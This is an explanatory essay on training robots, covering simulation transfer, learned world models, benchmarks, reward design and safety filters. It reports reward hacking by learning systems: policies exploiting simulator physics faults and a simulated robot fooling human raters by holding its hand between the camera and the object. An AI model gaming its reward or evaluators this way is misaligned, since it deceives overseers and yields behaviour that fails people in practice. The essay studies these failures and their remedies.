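Reinforcement learning improved on the imitation. The simulator started eight attempts from exactly the same situation, which is practically impossible with a real robot. A successful attempt earned 1 and a failure 0. The algorithm then scored each attempt by

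(R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of eight. If three attempts succeed, they score +1.29 each and the five failures −0.77, and the algorithm makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. A group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails provides no information, so the program discards it. This explains why the method needs a reasonably good policy to begin with. From the network with 67% success it reached 83%, but from the one with 40% it never got beyond 42%.

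With no real-world training data, the imitating network picked up the bowl in 17 of 30 trials on the real robot, and the improved network did so in 22. Five extra successes in 30 could be chance. The gain in simulation, from 67 to 83 successes in 100, is more convincing, although it is probably slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best version of the network on the same 100 starting situations. They also trained a version for many kinds of object. It succeeded 62% of the time in simulation, and they tested it only informally on the real robot.

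Two variants of the main imitating network did not transfer to the real robot. One used a different pretrained network to process the images, and the other output absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position. They succeeded in 42% and 45% of tests in simulation, but each failed all ten trials on the real robot. If they had kept the same share of their simulated success as the main network did, each would have had about a 1% chance of failing all ten. Performance in simulation is therefore weak evidence of performance on hardware until someone has compared the two for the same kind of policy.

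### When a policy exploits a fault in the physics

A learning algorithm can also exploit a simulator's errors, because it keeps any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that is possible only because of a programming fault.

Many simulators let two bodies overlap slightly, then push them apart with a force like that of a stiff spring. Suppose the program checks for contact every 0.02 seconds, and a robot's 2 kg hand approaches a box at 0.5 m/s. Between two checks, the hand can sink 1 cm into the box. With a spring stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the overlap stores ½ × 20,000 × 0.01² = 1 joule, but the hand's kinetic energy was 0.25 joules, so the simulator has created energy. A policy rewarded for moving heavy boxes could learn to jab at them instead of pushing, and a real box would hardly move when the arm hit it.

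Researchers have documented such behaviour since the 1990s. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures by selecting the ones that moved best. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), he warned that evolution would find and exploit any fault that leaks energy, even rounding errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories, including one about swimming creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly. Errors in the calculation added up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

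Reinforcement learning has produced similar results. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players in hide-and-seek. Some hiders learned to force ramps out through the walls of the playing area so that the seekers couldn't use them. Some seekers learned to run a ramp against a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. These behaviours resulted from flaws in the simulated physics rather than in the reward, but a badly specified reward can cause trouble even in a perfect simulator.

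However, poor transfer does not prove that a robot's controller exploited the simulator. The two FetchMan variants may instead have processed real images badly, and Rayyan and colleagues attribute one of the failures to the image network. Engineers can test for exploitation by watching the simulated robot for impossible movements and checking whether energy appears without a source.

Checking for contact more often would remove most of the fault in the box example, but it slows the simulation down. Noise helps against tricks that need precise timing. FetchMan's program disturbs every command slightly for a related reason, so that the network can't rely on replaying a fixed sequence. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995) that controllers evolved in simulation worked best on a small wheeled robot when the simulated noise matched the real noise. Transfer got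 worse when the simulation was much noisier than reality.

Varying the parameters is less effective against a fault that all the simulated copies share. If every simulated hand can sink into every box, jabbing works at any mass and friction. A second simulator that calculates contacts differently would probably expose the fault, and SONIC's test in MuJoCo can do this. The surest check is a trial on the real robot, with a speed limit and nobody within reach.

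### Who builds the simulator now

The engineers who train a policy usually write only a small part of its simulated world. The physics engine tends to come from a large company. SONIC learned in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, and Google Cloud's *Build safe, adaptive physical agents* advertises an engine by Google DeepMind and NVIDIA that runs up to 100 times faster than the standard version of MuJoCo. FetchMan's rooms came from MolmoSpaces, a public collection. Part of that collection comes from Holodeck, a system in which a language model chooses and arranges the furniture.

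Other companies reconstruct the place where the robot will work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that builds a simulation from recordings of a robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task. The system then creates thousands of versions by varying the objects, clutter, physics and camera positions. The company reports that policies trained only in these simulations work on real robots for hours, and that the simulations predict which policies will do better on hardware. These are the company's own claims about its product. If the simulations do predict performance on hardware, that would address the problem that FetchMan's failed variants revealed.

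An AI model can now do some of this work. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model for robots of different shapes. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* reports the company's statement that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, had generated thousands of simulated practice episodes from scenes filmed with real cameras. The robots learned from these episodes and from real demonstrations. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) adds that Argon also helped researchers work out from video recordings why a task had failed. Argon's part was to build the practice scenes, which differs from having a network learn a simulator's physics from video.

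Google DeepMind tested the new model at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids made by Apptronik took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars on the line needed them, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The company reports a 96% success rate from what it calls a pilot, but the press reports give neither the number of attempts nor the definition of a success. If the rate refers to single parts and the errors are independent, a tray of ten parts would be completely right about two times in three. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

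Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, said that the models lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. That is encouraging, but the models also trained on real demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the generated scenes contributed. Engineers could test this fairly by training the same model with and without Argon's scenes and comparing the two versions on the production line.

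Engineers can't inspect 150,000 generated rooms individually, so they rely on summaries, such as the range of friction coefficients or the share of scenes with a person in them, which cover only what somebody thought to count. A scene built from camera images can also contain the wrong friction coefficient, like the engineer's first guess about the box, and World Labs acknowledges that the weight and friction of real objects may be uncertain.

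## World models learned from video and interaction

Even when an AI model arranges the simulated scenes, their physics comes from equations that engineers wrote. A robot could instead learn from recordings to predict what will happen, or it could act without predictions.

### Brooks's argument against stored models

Around 1990 Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, argued for doing without. His slogan was "the world is its own best model", and the argument behind it has three premises:

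1. The surroundings are always up to date and contain every detail. Any description of them leaves things out and begins to age as soon as the robot stores it.
2. Building the description is the hardest part of the job. The robot has to turn raw sensor readings into a full list of objects and positions, and a mistake in the list misleads every plan based on it.
3. A robot rarely needs the full list. A few measurements, repeated often enough, are sufficient for what it is doing at the moment.

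Brooks concluded that engineers should connect sensors to motors through many simple behaviours and leave out the central model. Herbert, one of his group's robots, used this design to collect soda cans from desks. Its arm began to move when the arm's software sensed that the wheels had stopped, without a signal from a central program that the robot had reached a can. The hand closed when something interrupted a light beam between its fingers.

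The second premise was a fair criticism of Shakey, which needed painted blocks and special lighting to keep its list of facts correct. The third is weaker, because sensors only measure the present. David Kirsh replied in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that some activities require looking ahead, such as taking precautions against a future danger or dealing with what other people will do next. In the box example, the robot can measure the speed and correct it while the arm is pushing. Once the arm lets go, a robot that relies only on sensing has to wait until the box stops to see the result, and by then it is too late to correct the push.

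Brooks could answer that the robot should keep its hand on the box all the way to the mark, so that it doesn't need the friction coefficient. This is often sensible, but it doesn't help a robot that has to throw something or choose a route before setting out. Planning does need prediction, but a robot that has practised can release the box at the right speed without predicting anything. Researchers are now pursuing both learned predictors and learned policies that work without a predictor.

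### How a network learns to predict

Suppose a camera films the box. Much as in Ha and Schmidhuber's design, one network, the encoder, compresses the last few images into a short list of numbers, z. It needs several images because a single one shows where the box is but not how fast it is moving. A second network, the predictor, takes z and the arm's action u and estimates the next list:

ẑ' = f(z, u)

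The robot carries out the action, the encoder turns the new images into z', and training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between ẑ' and z'. The networks learn from the recordings that boxes slow down, so nobody has to write an equation for friction.

Engineers must rule out a trivial solution to this training, in which the encoder outputs the same list for every image and the prediction is always perfect but useless. One remedy is to make another network redraw the image from z, so that z has to retain what the image shows. Another is to compare the prediction with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which makes it harder for the two networks to end up producing a constant output.

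A planner can use the trained predictor to choose actions. It encodes a picture of the box on the mark as a list of numbers, then picks the actions whose final predicted list is closest to that one. Engineers can instead train a policy on the predictions.

The predictor can't account for differences that don't show up in its inputs. Two floors may look identical although the friction coefficient μ is 0.20 on one and 0.30 on the other. At 1.0 m/s the box slides 0.255 m on the first and 0.170 m on the second. A predictor trained to minimise the squared error on an equal mix of both would predict 0.212 m, which is wrong for each. To distinguish the floors, it would need a memory of an earlier slide on the same floor.

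### From a swinging pole to a million hours of video

In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published PILCO, a program that needed little practice to learn a control task because it learned to predict the effects of its actions. It recorded a few seconds of movement, fitted a Gaussian process to how each action changed the state, and used this model to predict how a whole attempt would go. It then adjusted the policy to improve the predicted result, tried the new policy on the hardware and added the results to its data. A motorised cart learned to swing up a pole and balance it after less than 20 seconds of practice.

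PILCO's efficiency depended on accounting for the uncertainty of its predictions. If the cost is the squared distance from the goal, the expected cost is the square of the average error plus the variance. On the rubber mat, the Gaussian process was fitted to slides at up to 2 m/s, and its prediction for 3 m/s had a standard deviation of 0.20 m. That adds 0.04 m² to the expected cost, as much as missing the mark by 20 cm. PILCO therefore tends to avoid actions whose outcomes it can't predict precisely. But engineers had to choose the few quantities that made up its state, and the method couldn't work from camera images.

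*DayDreamer* (2022), by Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues, replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks that could handle images. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. When the researchers began to push it, the robot adapted within ten minutes. Most of the practice took place in the predictor, but people still wrote the reward for standing upright and moving forward.

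An hour of robot data covers only one robot in one room, so Meta's researchers first trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the networks to predict the encodings of the hidden parts. This teaches a network how scenes tend to develop, but not what a robot's commands do, because the videos contain no commands. The researchers then trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an input.

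To move an object, the program compared possible movements with a goal picture, carried out the best one, then planned again. In laboratories that had contributed no training data, the arm picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video frames. People supplied intermediate pictures, such as one of the object in the gripper, so the program did not work out the order of the steps. It was also sensitive to the camera's position.

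### DreamDojo and the missing commands

In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the missing commands from the video. Their team, led by NVIDIA, assembled 44,711 hours of first-person recordings of people doing everyday jobs. One network condenses two successive frames into 32 numbers, and another uses the earlier frame and those numbers to reconstruct the later frame. Since 32 numbers can't hold a whole picture, training pushes the first network to encode what changed between the frames, which in these videos is mostly what the person did. The researchers call these 32 numbers a latent action.

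They then trained an existing video generator to predict the next frames from the current frame and the latent action. To fit it to a particular robot, they replaced the layer that receives actions and retrained the whole network on that robot's recordings, with real motor commands in place of the 32 numbers. A final stage cut the calculation steps per prediction from 35 to 4. The model generates almost 11 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer the robot in the generated video in real time, and can continue for a minute.

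The latent actions helped modestly. Training on human video with latent actions lowered the pixel error by roughly 7% and 9% on two sets of test videos with unfamiliar objects, compared with using no human video. Without the latent actions, the same human video lowered the error by about 5% on one set and not at all on the other. Pixel error is a crude measure, since most of each picture is background. Twelve volunteers also compared pairs of videos, one from the larger DreamDojo model and one from the original video generator fitted to the same robot. They judged the physics more correct in the DreamDojo video 73.5% of the time.

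The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that Jim Fan, a research director at NVIDIA, calls this "Simulation 2.0", with no physics engine and no hand-written dynamics. That fairly describes where the predictions come from, but a volunteer would probably accept a video in which the box stops 8 cm past the mark, as long as it slowed down smoothly. That error would be decisive when planning a push. Video of people also contains little information about force, because pushing a full box can look much the same as pushing an empty one.

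### SuperMimic's copy of a simulator

A learned predictor can be useful even when engineers already have the equations. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a humanoid to copy recorded human movements. Training SONIC on the same task had taken 128 graphics processors a week.

Training repeats three steps. First, the current policy controls robots in an ordinary simulator, MuJoCo Warp, and the program stores the results. A neural network then learns from these records to predict the robot's next eight states. The network also receives the simulated friction and the position of the torso's centre of mass, which the policy does not receive. Finally, the policy trains on the network's predictions for 32 steps at a time, or about two-thirds of a second, and a critic estimates the reward that would follow.

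The benefit comes mainly from neural networks being differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. With the slide formula and μ = 0.30, a box released at 0.60 m/s stops 10.9 cm short of the 17 cm mark. The derivative v/(μg) is 0.204, so an extra 0.1 m/s adds about 2 cm. Dividing the shortfall by the derivative and adding the result to the original speed gives 1.13 m/s, and repeating the calculation gives 1.01 and then 1.00 m/s. Finding the same speed by trial and error would have taken many pushes. The Orange Duck's *SuperTrack*, which predates SuperMimic, describes the same method for animated characters, with a learned model that replaces the simulator.

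After three hours of training on one processor, SuperMimic's policy earned more reward than the released version of SONIC, which used about 7,200 times as many processor-hours. SuperMimic's processor was up to 5.5 times faster, and it trained on less than half as much motion data, so Liao and colleagues claim only a more than 1,000-fold reduction. The policy failed on 25 of 129,514 movements, while SONIC failed on 179. After 9.8 hours of training on two processors, SuperMimic's policy completed all of them.

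These counts probably make SuperMimic look better than it is. SuperMimic appears to have been trained on the same 264 hours of movements used in the test, although SONIC's training data also included them. SONIC was trained in a different simulator, and it failed more often when its own developers moved it to MuJoCo. If Liao and colleagues ran the benchmark in their own simulator, SONIC had the same disadvantage there.

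In a smaller but fairer comparison, the researchers trained a standard reinforcement-learning method in the simulator with the same movements, reward and network sizes. SuperMimic reached 82% of the maximum reward within 1.2 hours on one processor. The standard method reached 60% in 18 hours, and only 72% with eight processors.

SuperMimic still depends on an engineered model. Its network learned only from MuJoCo Warp's output, so at best it is a fast, differentiable copy of equations that people wrote, including their mistakes. If the simulator has no rubber mats, the network has no examples of them. Liao and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations and suggest refining the network with data from real robots. They trained only on flat ground, without objects. On the real robot they show four movements, including a side roll and a 360° flip. These are impressive, but they are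 much weaker evidence than SONIC's hardware trials.

### Acting directly or imagining the result

Many of the robots now in trials have no explicit predictor. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on pictures and text, and engineers adapt it to output movements. For the box, it might return the next second of arm movement, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the arm pushed harder.

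World-action models start from a network trained on video. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes two ways to get actions from such a network. In joint prediction, a single policy outputs future images and actions together. With inverse dynamics, the program starts with a future image and infers which actions would lead to it. For example, it might generate an image of the box resting on the mark, then infer the push that would move it there.

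A model called a "world-action model" may predict results but not let a planner test different actions. A joint model predicts the result of the action it was already going to take, and if it learned mostly from successful demonstrations, it may predict success on any floor. DreamDojo, by contrast, accepts any command as an input, so a planner can use it to compare a hard push with a gentle one.

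The commercial argument for starting from video is that video already shows how things move. mimic robotics, which adapted a video generator for factory work at the carmaker Audi, claims that 30 minutes of robot data can be enough for a new task, while earlier methods needed 30 hours or more. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), video prediction accounted for over 95% of the cost of training the underlying model. The robot part is a small addition to a product for making films. Runway, a rival film-tool company, has released an open model of the same kind, *Praxis-1*.

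This evidence doesn't settle whether predicting video makes a robot better. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports the highest success rate on the RoboLab-120 test, with less than half the parameters of the best earlier open model. But RoboLab is a simulation, so this learned model's ranking depends on an engineered world model. A good test would train a video-based network and an image-based network on the same robot data and run both on the same real tasks.

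### Practice on real robots

A robot that learns by imitating demonstrations becomes roughly as good as its teachers, and is usually slower. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, published a method called RECAP in November 2025 that lets a vision-language-action model improve through its own attempts. Supervisors take over by remote control when the robot gets into trouble, and the program records their corrections too.

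The method adds a second network that estimates from camera images how many steps remain in the job. Suppose it estimates 40 steps, and ten steps later it estimates 20. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in ten, so those actions were 10 steps better than expected. The program labels actions that exceed a threshold on this measure as good and the rest as bad, then retrains the policy on all the data with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the label "good". Bad attempts are still useful for training because the policy learns from them how bad actions differ from good ones.

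Physical Intelligence reported that RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The second network predicts success but not what the scene will look like. Brooks might have approved, since the robot still chooses each action from its current images.

These models were specialists, each tuned by practice for its own task, but their successor, π0.7, handles many tasks with a single model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports the company's finding that π0.7 matches the specialists on laundry, espresso and box building. It trains on labelled recordings of mixed quality, much as RECAP did. It also brings back a predictor, a small world model that generates an image of what the next stage should look like. π0.7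 folded t-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial arm for which the company had collected no folding data.

It is harder to judge how far π0.7 goes beyond its training. It failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without help but succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Physical Intelligence had found only two training episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. The Decoder points out that in one of the public recordings, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The company concedes that with so much data, nobody can be certain which tasks are new.

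### How often somebody has to help

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, runs different models on the same real arm and measures how fast they work and how often they need help. These measures are a better guide to a working day than success rates chosen by a robot's maker. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) gives PhAIL's April 2026 figures for four open vision-language-action models on a pick-and-place job. The best reached 5% of human throughput, and a person had to step in about every four minutes, which would be about 120 times in an eight-hour shift. When the testers blocked a camera, the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T fell by 22 percentage points.

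"Human throughput" can mean the speed of a person working by hand or of a person operating the robot remotely. PhAIL's published scoring method uses remote operation on the same equipment as its standard. This is fairer for judging software, because the person is limited by the same gripper and arm. A factory manager deciding whether to buy the robot would care more about the comparison with manual work.

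PhAIL also records how long each attempt takes and tests whether the difference between two models could be due to chance. Many robot papers run 25 attempts or fewer for each condition. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 61% to 91%, so the ranking of two models can easily reverse when someone repeats the test.

An average score over many kinds of task also depends on which tasks are included. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked into why OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra briefly led a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks could have put one of them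 in first place.

The PhAIL figures are half a year old and cover only open models, so the best systems may be considerably better now. Still, the figures are consistent with the view of the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He has cut his minimum estimate for home robots from 15 years to six, but still considers reliability and safety the main bottleneck.

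### More data or more physics

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Some robotics companies now claim to see this in their own results. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a world-action model on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company reports that success on high-precision manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to between 80 and 90% as it added more video and kept the robot data the same. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the video, but the claim comes from a press release and needs independent confirmation.

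DreamDojo's published comparisons show less benefit from more data. The researchers trained one version on 884 hours of human video and another on all 44,711, about fifty times as much. The larger collection lowered pixel error by only 0.4 to 2%, depending on the test. However, both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the second spent less time on each video, and small differences in pixel error can hide important differences in physical accuracy.

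The opposing case is that robots obey known laws, so making a network learn them from scratch wastes data that is expensive to collect. Piccinini and colleagues add that the success of large language models also depended on built-in structure, such as the attention mechanism that lets a network relate distant words. On this view, physics is the natural structure to build into a robot's network, where it complements data. They acknowledge that systematic comparisons of methods for building it in remain limited.

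Some of the evidence for building in structure comes from video-based work itself. DreamDojo's designers fed each command only to the frames it could affect, instead of giving the network the whole sequence at once. This lowered the pixel error by about a quarter on tests with unusual actions. Training the smaller model on human video lowered it by about a tenth on the same tests. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different training runs. Even so, building in the rule that causes precede effects seems to have helped at least as much as the human video. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Flex-π* that video prediction gives a network no explicit signal about three-dimensional shape. They trained their network to predict shape and object identity as well, and report results up to two to six times better than the strongest alternatives on precise two-handed tasks.

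Causal order and three-dimensional shape are much weaker assumptions than a law of friction. The best evidence for building in stronger assumptions comes from work on residuals, such as the throwing arm, where the formula was roughly right for every throw and the network only had to correct it. But on the rubber mat, a built-in law of constant friction would hinder the network.

Video and equations are also useful for partly different things. Video shows thousands of rooms, objects and ways of doing a job that no engineer could write down. Equations help most with forces and contacts, which cameras barely record. From a million hours of video of sliding boxes, a network would learn how slippery floors usually are, but not how slippery a particular floor is. An engineer can work that out from one measured slide and the slide formula. Understanding Robots describes a company whose walking robot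 coped with almost every surface until it tripped on a high-friction carpet. The engineers responded by buying many carpets. This is the data-driven remedy, and it works until the robot meets another unfamiliar floor.

### What people still choose

Learned prediction takes the equations out of the engineers' hands but leaves them several decisions that shape what the robot does.

Gao, Liang and colleagues warn that robot recordings consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and that predictors trained on them often fail to respond to unusual commands. For example, if every recorded push moved a box to its target, the predictor may show the box arriving there even after a push that is much too weak. The people who choose the training data therefore have to decide to record failures as well.

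Engineers choose the architecture, including how far ahead the predictor looks. SuperMimic's policy earned a similar reward for copying movements with or without its critic. In simulation, however, the policy without the critic kept stumbling after a push of only 0.5 m/s, while the policy with it steadied itself within 2.4 seconds, even after much harder pushes. The policy practised in the predictor for two-thirds of a second at a time, and the rewards for recovering its balance could come later than that.

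Designers also choose the action interface, the set of commands that the network can issue. DreamDojo receives changes in joint position, and SuperMimic's policy outputs target angles for 29 joints. A network that can output only hand positions cannot directly limit how hard the hand presses, even if it has learned that some boxes are fragile.

Researchers also choose the goal. V-JEPA 2 is given its goal as a picture, which can show the box on the mark but not that the robot should go round a person to get it there. SuperMimic's reward adds up scores for position, orientation and speed, and subtracts penalties for jerky commands and for exceeding a joint's limits. Liao and colleagues took this reward from an earlier system and cut the weight of the joint-limit penalty from 10 to 2. The motion recordings don't show how much joint strain is acceptable for a closer imitation, so the researchers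 had to choose the weight themselves.

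## Goals and run-time limits set by engineers

Engineers can shape learned behaviour by choosing the goal of training, as with SuperMimic's joint-limit penalty. They can also set limits that apply while the robot is running, using a program that changes or blocks any command that looks dangerous.

### Rewards that people write

Suppose the box now stands on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.20. The mark and the table's edge are 0.17 m and 0.30 m beyond the release point. The engineer gives the robot one point for getting the box to the mark. A push at 2 m/s earns the point as the box passes over the mark, but the box then falls off the table. The engineer wanted the box to stop on the mark but left that out of the reward.

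A penalty for falling helps, but the engineer has to choose its size. Suppose a bold policy stops the box on the mark in 99 of 100 pushes and drops it once, while a cautious policy stops it on the mark in 90 pushes and falls short in the other ten. With one point for each success and a penalty of P points for a fall, the bold policy averages 0.99 − 0.01P and the cautious one 0.90. Training therefore favours the bold policy when P is less than 9. A large penalty discourages falls but does not rule them out.

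### Rewards that a language model writes

An engineer typically writes a reward, trains a policy, watches the result and adjusts the reward. *Eureka* (2023) automated this loop with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. GPT-4 received the simulator's code and a description of the task, and wrote several rewards as short programs. The system trained a policy with each. It then gave GPT-4 the most successful reward, with data on how each of its terms had changed during training, and asked for better versions.

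The researchers compared GPT-4's rewards with those written by the tasks' designers. GPT-4's rewards did at least as well on all nine tasks in one standard set and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, produced worse rewards, but they still matched or beat the human ones on most of the nine tasks. This suggests that much of the benefit came from repeated testing and revision.

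Most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and some very different ones performed much better. The researchers take this as a sign that the system can discover new principles of reward design. The result also means that engineers have to judge such a reward by the behaviour it produces rather than by how closely it resembles a familiar one.

People, not GPT-4, defined success by writing a score for each task, and the system kept the rewards whose policies scored best. If the score for the box task counts any contact with the mark as success, the same loop can keep a reward that trains the robot to send boxes across the mark and over the edge.

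Eureka's comparisons took place in simulation. Its successor, DrEureka (2024), also used GPT-4 to choose the ranges for domain randomisation. The system first tested how far each physical parameter could change before a trained policy failed, and GPT-4 then used those results to pick the ranges. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% further than policies trained with a human-written reward and human-chosen ranges. A robot hand completed almost 300% more turns of a cube in the same time. However, each comparison used one human design, and another engineer might have done better.

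In DrEureka, the language model supplies the reward and some of the assumptions about the world. For the table, it might choose a friction coefficient range of 0.25 to 0.35, which would exclude the real table's value. The engineer can easily check this range, whereas a weakness in a long reward program may only show up in the robot's behaviour.

### Goals that people show or say

People don't have to write a reward if the robot learns from demonstrations, but the goal of a demonstration can be ambiguous. Suppose a worker pushes the box to the mark ten times, and the mark is always 0.17 m away and under a lamp. The recordings are consistent with three goals: stop on the mark, stop under the lamp, or slide 0.17 m. If someone later moves the mark, the robot may keep pushing the box to the old place. The recordings also contain no falls, so they don't show how much worse a fall is than stopping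 short.

People can resolve much of this by varying the demonstrations, and they may not need many. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of the model in the Mercedes-Benz trials, typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, though it has already learned a great deal from other robots.

Giving a spoken instruction is even quicker. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which an Apollo 2 humanoid was given a single instruction to put the watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves, bent down and put it in the bin.

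The instruction left out most of what the speaker probably wanted, such as keeping the can upright and not bumping into anyone. The robot must have learned these preferences in training, if it learned them at all. Similarly, "push the box to the mark" doesn't mention the edge of the table. A person would understand that the box shouldn't fall, but an engineer can't assume that a network learned this in training.

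### The hand in front of the camera

Some movements are easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward that multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and a few other quantities. The robot trained on this reward did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on human judgements.

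To collect those judgements, the researchers showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A network learned a reward R that explained the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the robot on that reward. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

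e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) is the total predicted reward in clip A. If A scores one point more than B, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. The program asked about the pairs where it was least certain. The backflip took around 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

The same method failed when a simulated robot had to grasp an object. The robot moved its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the people watching the clips approved.

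This was an error in the goal. Nothing suggests that the simulator miscalculated how the hand moved. A real hand in front of a real camera could do the same thing, whereas a trick that exploits faulty physics usually fails on hardware. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the people could judge depth.

A robot sliding a box to a mark can fail because its world model is wrong or because its goal is wrong. If it aims to stop the box on the mark but wrongly assumes a friction coefficient of μ = 0.30, one measured slide can correct the model. If it is rewarded for touching the mark rather than for stopping the box there, its goal is wrong, and learning the true friction coefficient would only make it better at earning that reward.

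A learned reward makes the diagnosis harder because the network that supplies it can also be wrong. It might score a clip highly when people would have rejected it. Engineers can check for this by showing people more clips of the suspicious behaviour. If people reject them, the network's predictions of their preferences were wrong, and the new answers will help to correct it. If people approve, as they did with the hand, more answers of the same kind will reinforce the error. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

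### How close to the edge is safe?

Better rewards make falls less likely, but an engineer may want to rule out falls regardless of which policy is running. A safety filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors and replaces it if a model predicts that the action would break a limit.

For the box, it isn't enough to check that the box is still on the table. A box that is 5 cm from the edge and sliding at 1 m/s is still on the table, but it will certainly fall. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the robot can avoid failure from then on. If s is the distance left to the edge, the box belongs to the safe set when

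h = s − v²/(2μg)

is zero or more. The second term is the slide formula, so h is the gap that would remain between the box and the edge if the arm let go immediately.

With the release point 0.30 m from the edge, the filter can allow any release speed up to √(2μg × 0.30). The result depends on the friction coefficient that the engineer enters:

| Friction coefficient in the filter | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Slide on the real table (m) | Result |
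|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.45 | The box falls |
| 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.30 | The box stops at the very edge |
| 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.225 | 7.5 cm to spare |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.15 | The box can't reach the mark |

With the friction coefficient μ set to 0.30, the filter works as designed but still lets the box fall. If the engineer knows only that μ is at least 0.15, using 0.15 in the filter keeps the box on the table. The proof then shows that the box will not fall if μ is at least 0.15, but the engineer can't prove that condition mathematically. If somebody polishes the table and μ drops to 0.10, a box released at 0.94 m/s slides 0.45 m and falls.

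In the last row, the filter assumes μ = 0.10, the lower limit the engineer chose earlier when fitting the coefficient. It allows only 0.77 m/s, but the box needs 0.82 m/s to reach the mark, so this cautious assumption would make the job impossible on this table. Measuring the table's friction more precisely would let the engineer use a less cautious limit.

### Changing the command as little as possible

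The arm can also push the box too hard before the release point, so the filter has to work throughout the push. A control barrier function is a function h, positive inside the safe set, for which the robot always has some action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h shrink, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If h starts at h₀, it can never be smaller than h₀e^(−αt), which stays above zero. The robot therefore never leaves the safe set, provided that the model is right and the program updates the command often enough.

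For the box, s shrinks at speed v, and v changes at the rate u/m − μg. Putting both into the formula for h gives

dh/dt = −vu/(μmg)

so the gap shrinks only while the arm is pushing. The largest force that satisfies the inequality is

u = αhμmg/v

Suppose a 2 kg box is moving at 0.8 m/s, 0.50 m from the edge, and the engineer has chosen μ = 0.15 and α = 5 per second. Then h is 0.28 m and the largest allowed force is 5.2 N. If the policy proposes 4 N, the filter leaves the command unchanged, but it would reduce a 9.9 N command to 5.2 N.

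A robot with many motors can satisfy the inequality in many ways. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed a standard method in the 2010s, which chooses the command u that makes

‖u − u_proposed‖²

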